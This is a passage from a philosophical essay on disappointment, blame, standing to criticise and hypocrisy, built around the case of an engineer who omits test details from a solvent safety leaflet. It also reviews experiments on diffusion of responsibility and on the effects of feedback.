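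Another of Brady's objections applies to hope. Nobody has to hope for anything, so if disappointment depends on hope, a cynic who never thought much of Mara couldn't be disappointed in her, however bad the leaflet was. Telech and Dahan Katz reply that the hope needn't be consciously felt, and that it comes with regarding someone as a friend, a colleague or an ally. This is a good answer for people who have such a relationship with Mara, but not for those who don't.

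A critic can also express hope before anything has gone wrong. Martin thinks we can urge people to live up to a standard when we are afraid they will let us down. Sherman (2023) suggests that expressing hope can help bring people under shared norms. Fricker describes a similar idea that Bernard Williams had about blame. Someone who doesn't yet care about the reason she ignored may come to care about it because she wants the critic's respect. Mara's friend might say, before the leaflet goes to the printer, that she is sure Mara will find a way to mention the length of the tests. This could encourage Mara, but if the friend isn't at all sure, it is closer to flattery.

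### Giving up anger altogether

The philosopher Derk Pereboom would replace angry blame with responses such as disappointment, even when someone has done serious wrong. He thinks nobody has the control over their actions that they would need to deserve blame. On his account, resentment and indignation include the belief that the other person deserves this anger just because of what she did. He thinks that belief is always false, so we should give up these emotions. We could still express disappointment or sadness to tell people that they have mistreated us.

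More recently, Pereboom has also defended a kind of blame that consists in protest. The protest is mainly forward-looking, but it is appropriate partly because the past act was bad. Menges (2014), in *How Not to Defend Moral Blame*, notes that Martin Luther King Jr. and Gandhi may have fought for good causes without blaming anyone.

Menges (2020), in *Blame It on Disappointment*, agrees that we could live well without angry blame, but doesn't agree that replacing it with disappointment would be fairer. Suppose your partner promises to buy your favourite chocolate and comes home with fruit, saying that you wanted to lose weight anyway. You could be disappointed as you are when your team plays its best and loses. That would show that you care about chocolate, but not that you object to the broken promise. To do what anger does, your disappointment has to be about your partner's lack of goodwill.

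Disappointment of that kind hurts, for example when parents tell their children they are disappointed in them. Menges therefore asks why it should be fair to hurt people with disappointment if they have too little control over their actions for blame to be fair. Angry people, unlike disappointed people, falsely believe that their target deserves the anger, but this difference isn't enough to answer the question. If the false belief were the whole problem with anger, we could go on shouting at people as before, provided we dropped the belief.

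Menges doubts that angry people treat others worse than disappointed people do. He compares a partner who gives you a cold goodnight kiss with one who aggressively turns off the light, and thinks we might reasonably prefer the second. Someone who withdraws in disappointment can seem to be writing the other person off. Schönherr replies that we should compare mild disappointment with mild anger, and that writing someone off is an extreme form of disappointment, which we should compare with hatred. He is right that nobody writes Jonas off over a cauliflower. But how much a response hurts also depends on who it comes from. Her friend's mild disappointment might hurt Mara more than a stranger's fury.

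In this paper, Menges concludes that disappointment about someone's lack of goodwill needs the same kind of justification as blame, though he doesn't claim that disappointment is blame. If he is right, Mara's friend can't avoid the question of what Mara deserves by choosing disappointment over blame.

### Disappointment as a form of blame

Telech and Dahan Katz go further, arguing that being disappointed in someone is often a way of blaming them. They start from two cases. In one, a school official called Mr Williams alters test results so that his nephew wins a scholarship that a student called Mia had earned. In the other, Aness has mentored Vera, a younger environmental campaigner. Vera takes a large payment from a fossil fuel company, then publishes an article supporting its fracking project. Mia's parents would naturally be angry with Mr Williams, while Aness would be disappointed in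 Vera.

On their account, the difference lies in the relationship. Aness and Vera belong to a group whose members count on one another to uphold shared ideals. If the company's chief executive had written the article, Aness might be disappointed that it had appeared, but not disappointed in him. Likewise, if Mia's mother told Mr Williams that he had let her down, he could wonder who she was to be disappointed in him. She could still be angry, because anyone may demand honesty from an official.

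Telech and Dahan Katz count Aness's disappointment as blame because she disapproves of Vera for a failure that was Vera's fault. If Aness tells her, "You really let me down," she wants Vera to acknowledge the failure, feel guilty and make amends. The remark will hurt, and Vera could answer it with a good excuse. They think Aness could also be angry with Vera, but that her disappointment is the more intimate response.

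Schönherr explains the two cases more simply. He thinks Mr Williams did something seriously wrong, while Vera had moral reasons not to write the article but didn't act wrongly by writing it. This seems too generous to Vera. She took money from the company that wanted to frack, then wrote that there was "inconclusive evidence" that fracking contaminates nearby groundwater. If that was wrong, her case doesn't support his claim that disappointment is a response that doesn't involve blame, since Aness may be blaming her.

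Telech and Dahan Katz allow for disappointed blame of people who did nothing wrong, so in such cases their dispute with Schönherr is partly about the word "blame". But the accounts also differ about what the criticised person should feel. Schönherr thinks someone like Jonas should feel regret, not guilt, whereas a critic who is disappointed in Telech and Dahan Katz's sense wants him to feel guilty.

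They also disagree about withdrawal, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants Mara to improve, because a friend who keeps away from her can't help her rewrite the leaflet. Telech and Dahan Katz think people withdraw when they are disappointed that something has happened, because they face only a loss. In their view, someone disappointed in a person has somebody to talk to and wants an answer. They contrast this with contempt, which makes us complain about a person to others and shut her out.

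Wilco van Dijk and Marcel Zeelenberg's psychological description of disappointment, which Schönherr and Menges both quote, doesn't fit this well. It includes a tendency "to ignore and to avoid the other person", so disappointed people seem to withdraw from others as well as from bad news. Perhaps they speak up while they still have some hope and withdraw when they lose it. If so, Mara's friend should say something early.

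### Responsibility without blame

Hanna Pickard came to the problem through her work in a clinic for people with personality disorder, some of whom harm themselves or behave aggressively towards others. To help these patients change, the clinic's staff have to assume that patients have some choice about what they do. But patients who feel blamed may feel rejected, get worse or leave treatment. The staff therefore need to hold patients responsible without blaming them.

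Pickard argues that this is possible because judging that someone deserves blame is different from blaming them with feeling. On her account, blame stings because the blamer has hostile emotions and feels entitled to them. A clinician can tell a patient that he chose to hit someone and that this was wrong, and ask what he will do differently. She can also impose consequences, as long as she acts out of concern for him and others and not to make him suffer. Learning about a patient's history, which often includes abuse, helps staff control their hostility. Pickard and the legal scholar Nicola Lacey have proposed that criminal courts take a similar approach.

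Mara's friend could follow this advice by telling her, without hostility, that she chose to leave the information out and can choose to put it in. The friend might offer to help Mara draft an email to the person who approves the leaflet, and say that she won't recommend the solvent to anyone until the leaflet is accurate. But Pickard's clinician still judges that the patient acted wrongly, and leaves out only the anger, so the friend would first have to be confident that Mara acted wrongly. The approach also risks condescension, because Mara, unlike a patient, hasn't asked for help with her behaviour.

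Andrea Westlund's *Answerability Without Blame?* describes a way of criticising that reduces that risk by treating the other person as an equal in a conversation. Westlund distinguishes the emotion of blame from the act of blaming someone in words. The act can take several forms, and the destructive one is "strongly verdictive" blaming, in which the speaker passes judgment on the wrongdoer herself and treats her as deserving hostility. Westlund argues that this tends to end the conversation, which is especially harmful in therapy but can do similar damage elsewhere, and she sees no sharp line between therapy and the rest of life. A critic can instead hold someone answerable by asking her to explain what she did, without passing judgment on her as a person.

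On this approach, the friend would ask Mara why the leaflet doesn't give the length of the tests, and would have to want to know the answer. Most people would hear "How could you write this?" as a verdict rather than a question.

If Mara has no good answer, the friend will have to say so. This doesn't defeat Westlund's proposal, because the friend can reject Mara's reasons without condemning Mara. The friend can say that users need the information even if few of them read leaflets, and wait for Mara to reply. But if Mara admits that she left the information out only to keep her bonus, the friend will find it hard to think badly of that reason without thinking worse of her.

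### What each critic would say to Mara

Suppose the leaflet has now gone out without the extra sentence, and Mara's friend has just read it.

| Approach | What the friend would have to believe | What she might say | What she would do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schönherr | Leaving the sentence out was bad, whether or not it was wrong | "I'm disappointed that you left this out." | Perhaps keep her distance for a while |
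| Fricker | Mara had missed a concern that others were starting to raise | Nothing of this kind, because Mara knew about the problem | Consider whether Mara is to blame |
| Martin | Mara can live up to the ideal of a careful engineer | "I know you can get it into the next edition." | Keep encouraging her |
| Telech and Dahan Katz | Mara is at fault for betraying an ideal they share | "You let me down. We both care about this." | Wait for her to admit it and make amends |
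| Pereboom | The leaflet puts people at risk, but Mara doesn't deserve anger | "This makes me sad, and it mustn't happen again." | Work with her to prevent it |
| Pickard | Mara did wrong and could have done otherwise | "You chose this, and you can put it right. How can I help?" | Agree on a step and hold her to it |
| Westlund | The omission needs explaining | "Why doesn't it say how long the tests were?" | Listen, and argue if the answer is poor |

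If Mara replies that she had no duty to include the sentence, a friend who follows Schönherr can accept this and stay disappointed. But to accept it, a friend who follows Pickard would have to take back what she said, because she began by judging that Mara did wrong.

They also differ over who can be disappointed in Mara. Suppose the owner of a workshop that uses the solvent has never met her. On Telech and Dahan Katz's view, the owner can be angry with Mara but not disappointed in her, because they share no history. Schönherr sets no such condition, so the owner could be disappointed as soon as she learned what Mara had left out. Still, it would be odd for her to tell a stranger that she had hoped for better. It would be more natural to ask why the leaflet didn't give the length of the tests, since she and her staff are breathing the vapour.

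Mara's friend should also ask before she expresses disappointment, because she has only seen the printed leaflet. If the company's lawyers cut the sentence after Mara had fought for it, the friend has no reason to be disappointed in her. If Mara shrugs and says that nobody reads these things, the friend has better grounds for disappointment, but she also has to decide what to do about it. She loses her chance to influence the next edition if she withdraws, but if she carries on as though nothing had happened, Mara may conclude that the omission wasn't very important.

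## When blame is still right and who may express it

If Mara's critics only ask questions and make suggestions, the other engineers may never hear anyone say that it is wrong to sell a solvent after two weeks of testing its vapour on rats. In *Responsibility and reproach*, Cheshire Calhoun (1989) argued for speaking more bluntly when a wrong is widely accepted.

She had in mind sexist practices so ordinary that many men who took part in them were not blameworthy. She thought it was sometimes right to reproach even these men, because people learn what morality requires partly by seeing that those who ignore it face reproach. If we excuse every participant, the practice continues to look acceptable.

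### The point of reproach and its justification

In *Relating Responsibly*, Krawec explains how the justification of reproach differs from its point. Reproach is justified only if we could reasonably expect the person to have known better. Its point is the good it does. It can teach people that a practice is wrong and motivate them to stop taking part, and it reminds them that they can rise above what society has taught them.

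In what Calhoun calls a normal moral context, people broadly agree about which acts are wrong, so a thief can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know theft was wrong. In an abnormal moral context, it is not yet common knowledge that an act is wrong. Reproach is therefore least justified in abnormal contexts, although people could learn the most from it there.

Suppose an engineer at Mara's firm has worked for thirty years in companies that test solvents on rats for two weeks, and has never met anyone who questioned the practice. A campaigner accuses her of helping to experiment on workers without their consent. The engineer may not deserve the accusation, but it may lead her to ask for longer tests.

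According to Krawec, Calhoun also thought there is little point in reproaching people who know better, since they are probably already educated and motivated. This is hard to accept, because people can know better and still do wrong. Mara knew what the leaflet left out and wrote it anyway, and drivers who know the speed limit still break it. Reproaching people like Mara may have a point, and it is also easier to justify.

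The main objection is that undeserved reproach uses people unfairly. The campaigner hurts the older engineer to benefit the workers and educate her colleagues, much as a court might convict an innocent man to deter burglars. Calhoun's defenders can reply that a reproach is much milder than a prison sentence, and that the engineer can answer back. Reproach also shows her some respect, whereas someone who says that she can't help what the industry taught her is close to taking Strawson's objective attitude towards her. These replies seem to justify telling her plainly that the practice is wrong. They don't justify shunning her or getting her dismissed, because that would penalise her seriously for something she could not have known was wrong.

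Krawec argues that reproach can be justified as well as useful. Drawing on the philosophers Françoise Baylis and Carolyn McLeod, Krawec says that people can examine and revise the attitudes they absorbed while growing up, so someone who never does so is herself at fault. But Krawec also agrees with McLeod that we can't examine our values properly until other people show us an alternative, and the older engineer has never met such people. The argument works better for her colleagues who have heard the criticism and dismissed it.

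### Contributors who remain blameworthy

Calhoun's problem doesn't arise for everyone who contributes to a collective harm. Some people remain blameworthy on most views:

- **People with power over the outcome.** The chief executive can postpone the launch. Zheng agrees with McKeown that powerful people are more often blameworthy, because social structures constrain them less.
- **People who deceive others.** An engineer who writes that the firm has fully tested the vapour is lying.
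- **People who avoid finding out.** A director who tells the tester never to put bad news in writing has caused his own ignorance.
- **People who obstruct a remedy.** A manager who pays a trade association to block a law on longer tests is doing more than his share of an ordinary job. He is trying to stop other people from putting things right.

Zheng is confident that even some powerful people are not blameworthy for their part in structural wrongs. One example might be a chief executive who took over the day before the launch and whose staff assured him that the tests were complete.

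Giving up blame altogether could also help the wrong people. Michelle Ciurria argues that we already distribute blame unfairly, partly because familiar stories about wrongdoing leave out privileged people, and she wants to use blame to expose such stories. At Mara's firm, the story might be that "the testing process failed", which leaves out the person who shortened it. The injured workers would object to that account, but a critic who opposes all blame would accept it.

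### Recklessness and wilful ignorance

A person is reckless if she knowingly takes a serious risk with other people's safety without a good enough reason. She is wilfully ignorant if she suspects an unwelcome truth and avoids confirming it, often so that she can later say she didn't know. Four versions of a decision by Mara show how both differ from carelessness and honest error.

In the first case, Mara is asked to approve a nozzle that sprays the solvent as a fine mist. She knows that nobody has tested the mist, but she approves the nozzle because the launch is on Friday. She is reckless even if the mist turns out to be harmless, and even though she hopes nobody will get hurt.

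In the second case, the tester has studied the mist and emails her a report headed "Worrying results". She deletes it unread, because if she read it she would have to delay the nozzle. In the third, she means to read the report but overlooks it in a week when she gets four hundred emails. In the fourth, she reads it carefully, but someone has forged the figures.

The forged report gives Mara a good excuse. Overlooking the email may be negligent, depending on how easily she could have kept track of it. Deleting it seems about as bad as recklessly approving the nozzle, although she knows less about the mist. She knows enough to guess what the report might contain, and she chooses to stay ignorant because it is convenient.

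Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 that ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier wrong that the person knowingly committed. This explains why deleting the email does not excuse Mara, provided she knew she ought to read it. But Rosen's view would also excuse a chief executive who had never thought that strangers' lungs were his concern, since he never acted against his conscience.

Elinor Mason avoids this result by distinguishing two sorts of blameworthiness. The ordinary sort requires a person to know that she is acting wrongly. The other, which Mason calls objective blameworthiness, applies to people who don't know this but whose ignorance shows bad will. The chief executive would be blameworthy in this second way. Mason allows that an unfortunate upbringing can weaken the case for blame, so the older engineer might still not be blameworthy if her training affected her in a similar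 way.

It is often hard to tell whether someone could not have known that a practice was wrong or preferred not to know. Michele Moody-Adams doubts that a culture can make its members unable to see that something is wrong. Benson's reply to her, *Culture and Responsibility*, reports her suggestion that the usual evidence for such inability may show only that people chose not to know. If she is right, fewer people have the excuse that Calhoun gives them. The age of a custom is consistent with either explanation. Learning that the older engineer had left the room whenever a toxicologist began to speak would more strongly suggest a choice not to know.

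Mara's position is closest to the first version, since she has always known that nobody has tested the solvent properly. But a critic who calls her reckless just for staying in her job would have to show that her staying adds to the risk, and the replacement argument makes that difficult. It is easier to call her reckless for approving the nozzle, because that decision is hers.

### Criticising opponents

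Suppose the chief executive is lobbying against a bill that would require a ninety-day inhalation study. An engineer asks him whether he wants workers to breathe safely. He says that of course he does, and continues lobbying. Gentle criticism seems to suit friends and allies, who share the critic's ideals, better than opponents who are defending the harm.

Zheng calls this "a formidable objection" and concedes that victims may be justified in resenting and blaming those who harm them. They may have a special right to do so, and they may be better placed than outsiders to judge who is at fault. But she thinks we should develop formative criticism even for people who deserve a sanction, because penalties need to come with ways for offenders to reform, and today's opponents will still be members of any fairer society that replaces this one. She also suggests seeing them as products of long social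 processes who could act better under other arrangements.

This is a good reason to treat the chief executive as capable of improving, but a weak reason to spare him blame while he is lobbying. His critics could condemn what he is doing now, try to defeat him, and help his firm design better tests once the bill has passed. Zheng would probably accept this, since she thinks we may have to go through blame and resentment to end an injustice but should not stop there.

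Opposing someone doesn't always require blaming him, though. Like Gandhi and King in Menges's example, the engineers could campaign for the bill without resenting anyone. But they might lose the public lesson that Calhoun cared about. If nobody says it is wrong to block the bill, legislators may treat the disagreement as an ordinary dispute over costs.

Some people who defend the launch are not opponents in this sense. A manager may sincerely believe that the new solvent is safer than the one workshops use now. She may be wrong, but a critic should look at her evidence before accusing her.

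### Hypocrisy and standing

Even if Mara deserves blame, it doesn't follow that everyone may blame her. Brink and Nelkin point out that blaming a blameworthy person can be inappropriate. One possible reason is that the critic lacks standing, the entitlement to criticise. The most widely accepted condition is that people lose standing to blame someone for a wrong if they are guilty of the same wrong and their blame is hypocritical.

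In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, Fritz and Miller give the example of Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on a law school entrance test. Jeff finds out that Kate cheated and reproaches her, and she asks who he is to blame her. Fritz and Miller think that Jeff makes an unjustified exception of himself and so rejects the equality of persons, which is what gives people the standing to blame one another.

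Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has challenged this explanation with the case of the hypercrite, who blames herself severely for small faults and overlooks worse ones in others. Like the hypocrite, she treats people unequally, but it seems odd to say that she loses her standing to blame others as a result. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* defends the explanation against this and two other challenges.

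Some philosophers extend the charge to people who have not committed the wrong but would have done so. In an example from Isserow's *Varieties of hypocrisy and the standing to blame*, Jack blames his friend Gerald for being rude to a barista, though Jack would have been just as rude in Gerald's place. If this is enough to remove a critic's standing, very few people could blame Mara, because most engineers with her salary and her manager would probably have written the same leaflet. It would also be very hard to know who had standing. That is some reason to judge critics' standing only by what they have done.

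Even the ordinary condition excludes many critics of collective harm. Zheng observes that we easily notice habits we have already given up and blame others who still have them, while overlooking our own harmful habits. In the solvent industry, the people who know most about poor testing have usually worked on poorly tested products.

### Whether critics must be better

In *Let's See You Do Better* (*Ergo*, 2023), Todd defends a stricter rule for all criticism of people, moral or not. You may criticise someone by a standard only if you are better than they are by that standard. Todd starts from a common retort. Dan mocks Lucy's drawing of a dragon, and she tells him to do better. If Dan then draws a splendid dragon, his criticism stands, but if his is just as bad, he must take it back. Todd argues that the ban on hypocritical blame follows from this "be better" norm, because blame is a kind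 of criticism.

One obvious objection is that people may criticise films without being able to make one. Todd replies that we must identify what the critic is objecting to. When Charlie, a teacher, tells his friend Pavel, a professional kitchen fitter, that his tiles are uneven, he is really complaining that Pavel is passing off poor work as professional. Charlie doesn't do that, so he is better than Pavel in this respect.

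The norm differs from Fritz and Miller's account on critics who also blame themselves. Todd imagines two vegetarians who both give in and order meat on the same day. One may say they both did wrong, but she may not rage at the other, however angry she is with herself. The example is persuasive, but partly because Todd has her say "you contemptible animal killer", which would be excessive even from a strict vegetarian.

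Suppose several people angrily blame Mara for the leaflet:

| Critic | Standing according to Fritz and Miller | Standing according to Todd |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer who wrote a similar leaflet last month and blames only Mara | No | No |
| An engineer who wrote one last month and blames himself equally | Yes | No |
| An engineer who wrote one five years ago, blames herself for it and has not done it since | Yes | Probably, because she is better now |
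| A workshop owner who has always been honest about safety | Yes | Yes |

Todd's reply about Pavel makes the norm easier to satisfy than it first seems, because a critic can often find some way in which he is better than the person he blames. The engineer who wrote a similar leaflet last month might say that he at least felt bad about it. Todd accepts this kind of reasoning from a lapsed vegetarian, who may blame people for eating meat without regret. So the norm may do less to restrain critics than to make them choose their complaint carefully.

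Taken strictly, however, the norm would silence people whose criticism matters most. If all 300 engineers are equally at fault, none of them may blame another, and only outsiders who know less about the tests can do so. Brunero, in *Hypocrisy and Conditional Requirements*, offers a way round this by distinguishing two rules against hypocrisy:

- If you do something yourself, morality requires you not to criticise others for doing it.
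- Morality requires you not to combine doing something with criticising others for it.

Under the first rule, doing wrong gives you a moral reason to keep quiet. Brunero thinks this is a mistake. Members of a criminal gang should stop what they are doing, and they should also criticise members who carry on. It would be strange if a gangster's own crimes gave him a reason to stay silent about everyone else's. The second rule avoids this because he can obey it by giving up crime. Similarly, an engineer who wants to blame Mara can correct his own leaflet first. If he blames her without correcting it, he has broken the rule, but his bad leaflet has not given him a reason to ignore hers.

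Daniela Dover's *The Walk and the Talk* (2019) raises deeper doubts about such conditions by questioning the belief that we shouldn't criticise others for wrongs we have committed ourselves. She thinks this belief appeals to us partly because we tend to see criticism as either a social penalty or a lesson. It seems unfair for one cheat to penalise another, and presumptuous for him to teach her honesty. But according to Zheng, Dover thinks criticism can also begin a conversation in which both people examine themselves. A critic who has done the same thing may then be especially useful, because he knows why people do it.

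### Feedback from someone who does the same

Zheng claims that hypocrisy is much less of a problem for formative criticism, because the critic is offering help rather than imposing a penalty. An athlete can give useful feedback to a more able teammate, and someone who contributes to an injustice can remind others that they contribute too.

One of Todd's own cases makes this less certain. Rebecca is struggling to plaster a wall while her father, Ross, an electrical engineer, tells her to put less on the plate and spread it more evenly. She tells him to do it better himself. Ross's remarks look like formative criticism, because each points out a fault and suggests an improvement, but Todd treats them as criticism that Ross may make only if he is good enough at plastering.

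Todd allows people to point out a fault without criticising anyone. In a film about Thomas Edison, the inventor tells a workman that a spring is too strong, and the workman says he would like to see Edison make a better one. Edison answers that "a fellow can tell a bad egg without being able to lay one." Todd agrees, as long as Edison is only pointing out that the spring won't work. So Todd and Zheng could agree that anyone may tell Mara what the leaflet leaves out, but they would disagree about how often such a remark also criticises her.

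The comparison with sport is also weak because the less able athlete can't do what she recommends, whereas an engineer who left the same sentence out of his own leaflet could easily add it. If he urges Mara to add it without adding it himself, his suggestion is still a good one, but she may reasonably doubt that he thinks it matters. He would do much better to say, "I left it out of mine as well, and I think we should both put it in."

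That remark would sound different coming from the manager who had ordered Mara to cut the sentence. He would be pointing out a fault he helped cause, and unless he admitted this and withdrew the order, he would be leaving her to answer for a decision they share. Zheng's claim therefore holds best for critics who are open about their own part and willing to change it.

### Whether angry blame defeats its own purpose

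Critics of angry blame often call it counterproductive. Wang (2025), in *What Is Counterproductive About Angry Blame?*, argues that this claim is partly philosophical, so psychology alone can't settle it. A practice is counterproductive only if it tends to defeat one of its own aims, or an aim of some larger practice it belongs to. Studying all night before an exam is counterproductive because it lowers the mark the student was trying to raise, not because it harms her health. Evidence that angry blame upsets people or often fails to change them therefore doesn't show that it is counterproductive unless we also know what angry blame is for.

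Nussbaum argues that angry people want payback, which does nothing to relieve the victim's suffering. Pereboom argues that anger distorts our judgment of how blameworthy people are and alienates the people we hope to improve. Wang thinks both face a dilemma. If they say these faults are essential to angry blame, its defenders can point to cases without them, such as anger at someone we love and have no wish to hurt. If the faults are only common side effects, we might try to get rid of them and keep the anger.

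Wang's own argument starts from two good things that angry blame does:

1. Angry blame serves both to protest against a wrong and to start a moral dialogue.
2. In a genuine dialogue, the blamer must be ready to suspend her judgment and her anger, at least for a time, if the other person disagrees on equally good evidence.
3. To protest through anger, she must be ready to stay angry despite such disagreement, because her anger is her way of standing up for herself.
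4. So angry blame serves one of its functions in a way that undermines the other.

Suppose the workshop owner angrily tells Mara that the leaflet was a disgrace. Mara has seen the same evidence and replies that a longer leaflet would have gone unread. Wang thinks the owner should put her anger aside while they consider this reply if she wants a dialogue, but keep it if she is protesting on behalf of her staff.

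The second premise is demanding, because people can listen carefully, and sometimes change their minds, without suspending their view whenever an equally informed person disagrees. Wang considers a similar objection, that a physics teacher can have a real dialogue with students who know less than she does. He replies that blame, unlike teaching, already sets the two people against each other over the question they are discussing. His reply shows that talking openly while angry is hard, but not that it is impossible.

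Wang concludes that the practice needs radical changes and suggests, among other things, treating blame as a process with several stages. The workshop owner could protest first and listen later. If people can manage this, the two functions conflict less than they seem to, since nobody has to perform both at once.

The conflict also matters less when a critic wants only one of the two. Workers with damaged lungs who shout at the chief executive may not want to reconsider their view with him, and their protest doesn't fail because he stops listening. Mara's friend has more to lose by shouting, because she still wants to hear why Mara left the sentence out.

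## What blame and criticism do to behaviour

Wang is right that evidence alone can't show whether angry blame defeats its own purpose. But a critic who wants Mara to improve the next leaflet still needs to know what people tend to do when told they have contributed to a harm. Researchers seem not to have run experiments on anyone quite like her, a professional who knowingly adds a little to a slow harm and hears about it from a friend. They have studied parts of her situation, mostly with strangers, small sums of money and questionnaires.

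### Mice, money and groups of eight

For *Morals and Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech offered people in Germany ten euros to let the experimenters kill a healthy mouse. About 46% of those who decided alone took the money. Other participants traded in a market, where a seller had a mouse, a buyer had 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed on a price. About 72% of sellers who bargained with a single buyer were willing to accept ten euros or less. In a market with several buyers and sellers, the figure was about 76%, and prices fell as trading went on.

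Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, but other economists dispute this. In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2014) call the claim unfounded and think the results support the opposite reading. *Morals and Markets*, a critique in *Libertarian Papers* with the same title as Falk and Szech's paper, objects that the market groups differed from the lone deciders in more than one way. For example, the traders had several rounds to decide, and the lone deciders had only one. When other researchers had people decide alone repeatedly, those people also became more willing to take the money, so repetition may matter more than trading.

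A later experiment is closer to Mara's case because it isolates the effect of thinking that someone else will do it anyway. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) had 124 people each decide alone whether to have one mouse killed, again for ten euros. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight about eight mice. Each member who agreed to the killing got ten euros, and all eight mice died if at least one member agreed. Nobody knew what the others had chosen. Of those deciding alone, 46.0% agreed, compared with 58.6% of those in groups (p = 0.04), and the mice died in every group.

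Falk and colleagues then replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. Each person could keep ten euros or give them up. If someone deciding alone gave them up, the charity got fifteen euros. In groups of eight, the charity got 120 euros only if all eight gave up their money. In some groups, everyone decided at the same time. In others, people took turns and knew what those before them had done. Everyone in the groups and most of those who had decided alone then unexpectedly had to decide again.

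| Share choosing the money | Alone | Groups deciding at once | Groups deciding in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 46.0% | 58.6% | not tested |
| Charity, first round | 39.7% | 58.3% | 72.1% |
| Charity, second round | about 40% | 70.8% | 86.3% |

When people took turns, about a third took the money while they could still save the donation, compared with about 95% of those who learned that somebody had already ruined it.

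The experimenters also asked participants how likely it was that all seven others in their group had refused the money, since only then could their own refusal make a difference. People who gave lower estimates took the money more often. Most people's estimates were far too high. In the charity groups that decided at once, the true chance was about 0.2%, given how people chose. In the second round, after learning that the donation was lost, people lowered their estimates and behaved more selfishly.

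This is awkward for a critic who hopes Mara will act better once she thinks carefully about the odds. If she has been overestimating her influence, an honest calculation may weaken her resolve. A critic who expects that would do better to talk about something Mara controls, such as the leaflet, or about what forty engineers could do together.

Other motives may explain part of the difference between groups and people deciding alone. As Falk and colleagues point out, people may resent giving up ten euros while others in their group take it. Someone who accepts the inefficacy argument will also deny that agreeing was wrong. But in the mouse experiment, 17.9% of those who were sure that their choice would change nothing still refused the money.

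The participants were strangers who could not talk to one another and had a few minutes to decide about a certain and immediate harm, whereas Mara has months, a salary at stake and colleagues she could ask. The experiments help to explain why people in her position carry on, but nobody in them was criticised, so they don't show what would happen if a friend objected. They do suggest that it matters how a firm divides up decisions. An engineer who alone has to sign the safety section of a leaflet is more like the lone decider than any of eight people who each initial it would be.

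### Showing concern for the people criticised

People often assume that critics of their group don't care what happens to its members. In *Expressing Dual Concern in Criticism for Wrongdoing*, Howe, Shepherd and colleagues (2023) asked 160 American liberals whether conservatives were hurting the country. Of the 150 who said yes, 87% also agreed that conservatives deserved a voice and that people should care for them. Conservatives guessed that only 41% of these critics would agree. Liberals underestimated the share of their conservative critics who felt this way about them by about as much.

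In five experiments, Howe and colleagues tested whether a critic could persuade more people by correcting this assumption. Every participant belonged to the group being criticised. Some read criticism that expressed concern only for the group's victims. Others read the same criticism with added concern for the group itself. The critic might say, for instance, that survey workers rush their work and that the firms that hire them give confusing instructions and never thank them.

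| Who was criticised, and for what | Participants | Agreement, concern for victims only | Agreement, concern for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online survey workers, for careless work | 219 | 3.28 | 3.92 |
| Democrats, for prejudice against Republicans | 139 | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Democrats and Republicans, for the harm their side's ideas do | 189 | 3.18 | 3.64 |
| Californians, for their state's treatment of Mexico | 116 | 2.67 | 3.23 |
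| People who dislike some group, for prejudice against it | 125 | 1.30 | 2.18 |

The first four experiments used a scale from 1 to 7, and the last used a six-point scale. Agreement rose by 0.46 to 1.40 points. The smallest rise, in the third experiment, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

Praise was much less effective than concern. A third group of survey workers read the criticism with remarks such as "I like Workers a lot", and their agreement (3.41) was hardly higher than with the criticism alone. In the experiment with Democrats, the message that expressed no concern for them included similar compliments and also did badly.

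Even with the added concern, average agreement never rose above 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale. Adding concern made people reject the criticism less firmly, but it didn't persuade most of them. The experiments also had no group that read no criticism, so they can't show whether either message was better than saying nothing. They measured what people said right after reading a few sentences from a stranger, and in one case whether they would still buy from the critic's company, but they didn't require anyone to change their behaviour.

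Mara's friend could still learn from how these messages worked. She might say that the managers have given the engineers an unfair deadline, and that the leaflet still needs a sentence about the tests. The message to Californians similarly added that the federal government treated California unfairly. Balancing the criticism with a complaint that workers never read leaflets would be worse, because that would shift some of the fault onto the people at risk.

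Howe and colleagues warn that victims may dislike hearing a critic sympathise with those who harm them, and that people who already agree may be more willing to act on a message that is only about the victims. They also cite research by Matthew Hornsey and others, which found that people accept criticism of their group more readily from its own members. Disqualifying critics for taking part in the same wrong would therefore rule out the engineer who wrote a similar leaflet last month, who may be the person Mara is most willing to hear.

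### Feedback that makes people do worse

There is far more evidence on feedback about performance than on moral criticism. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 results based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, which would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 66th percentile. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse.

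Bad news doesn't seem to be the reason, since Kluger and DeNisi reported in a later summary that telling people about their failures had much the same average effect as telling them about their successes. Their explanation, which they called preliminary, was that feedback works best when it directs people's attention to the task and less well when it makes them think about themselves. If that is right, "the leaflet doesn't say how long the tests were" should help more than "I thought you were better than this", and "you're a wonderful engineer" may not help much either.

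Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, analysed 435 studies of more than 61,000 students and found a similar average effect of 0.48 standard deviations. They advise against regarding feedback as a single kind of treatment because the results varied so much. The effect depended heavily on how much information the feedback contained. Feedback affected students' thinking and physical skills more than their motivation or behaviour.

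That last result limits what we can learn about Mara from Zheng's driving instructor. A learner brakes late because she hasn't yet mastered braking, whereas Mara already knows how to write a sentence about a two-week test. If she lacks motivation or her manager's permission, her friend needs feedback to help with the kind of problem where it works least well.

Doctors are more like Mara than students are, because they are trained professionals whose routine choices affect other people's health. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 292 randomised trials in which health professionals, usually physicians, received data about their own practice. Most of the trials concerned prescribing or ordering tests. Feedback raised the share of cases in which the professionals followed recommended practice by an average of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1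 to 8.2). The median gain was only 2.7 points, and about a quarter of the comparisons showed no gain. The reviewers judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias.

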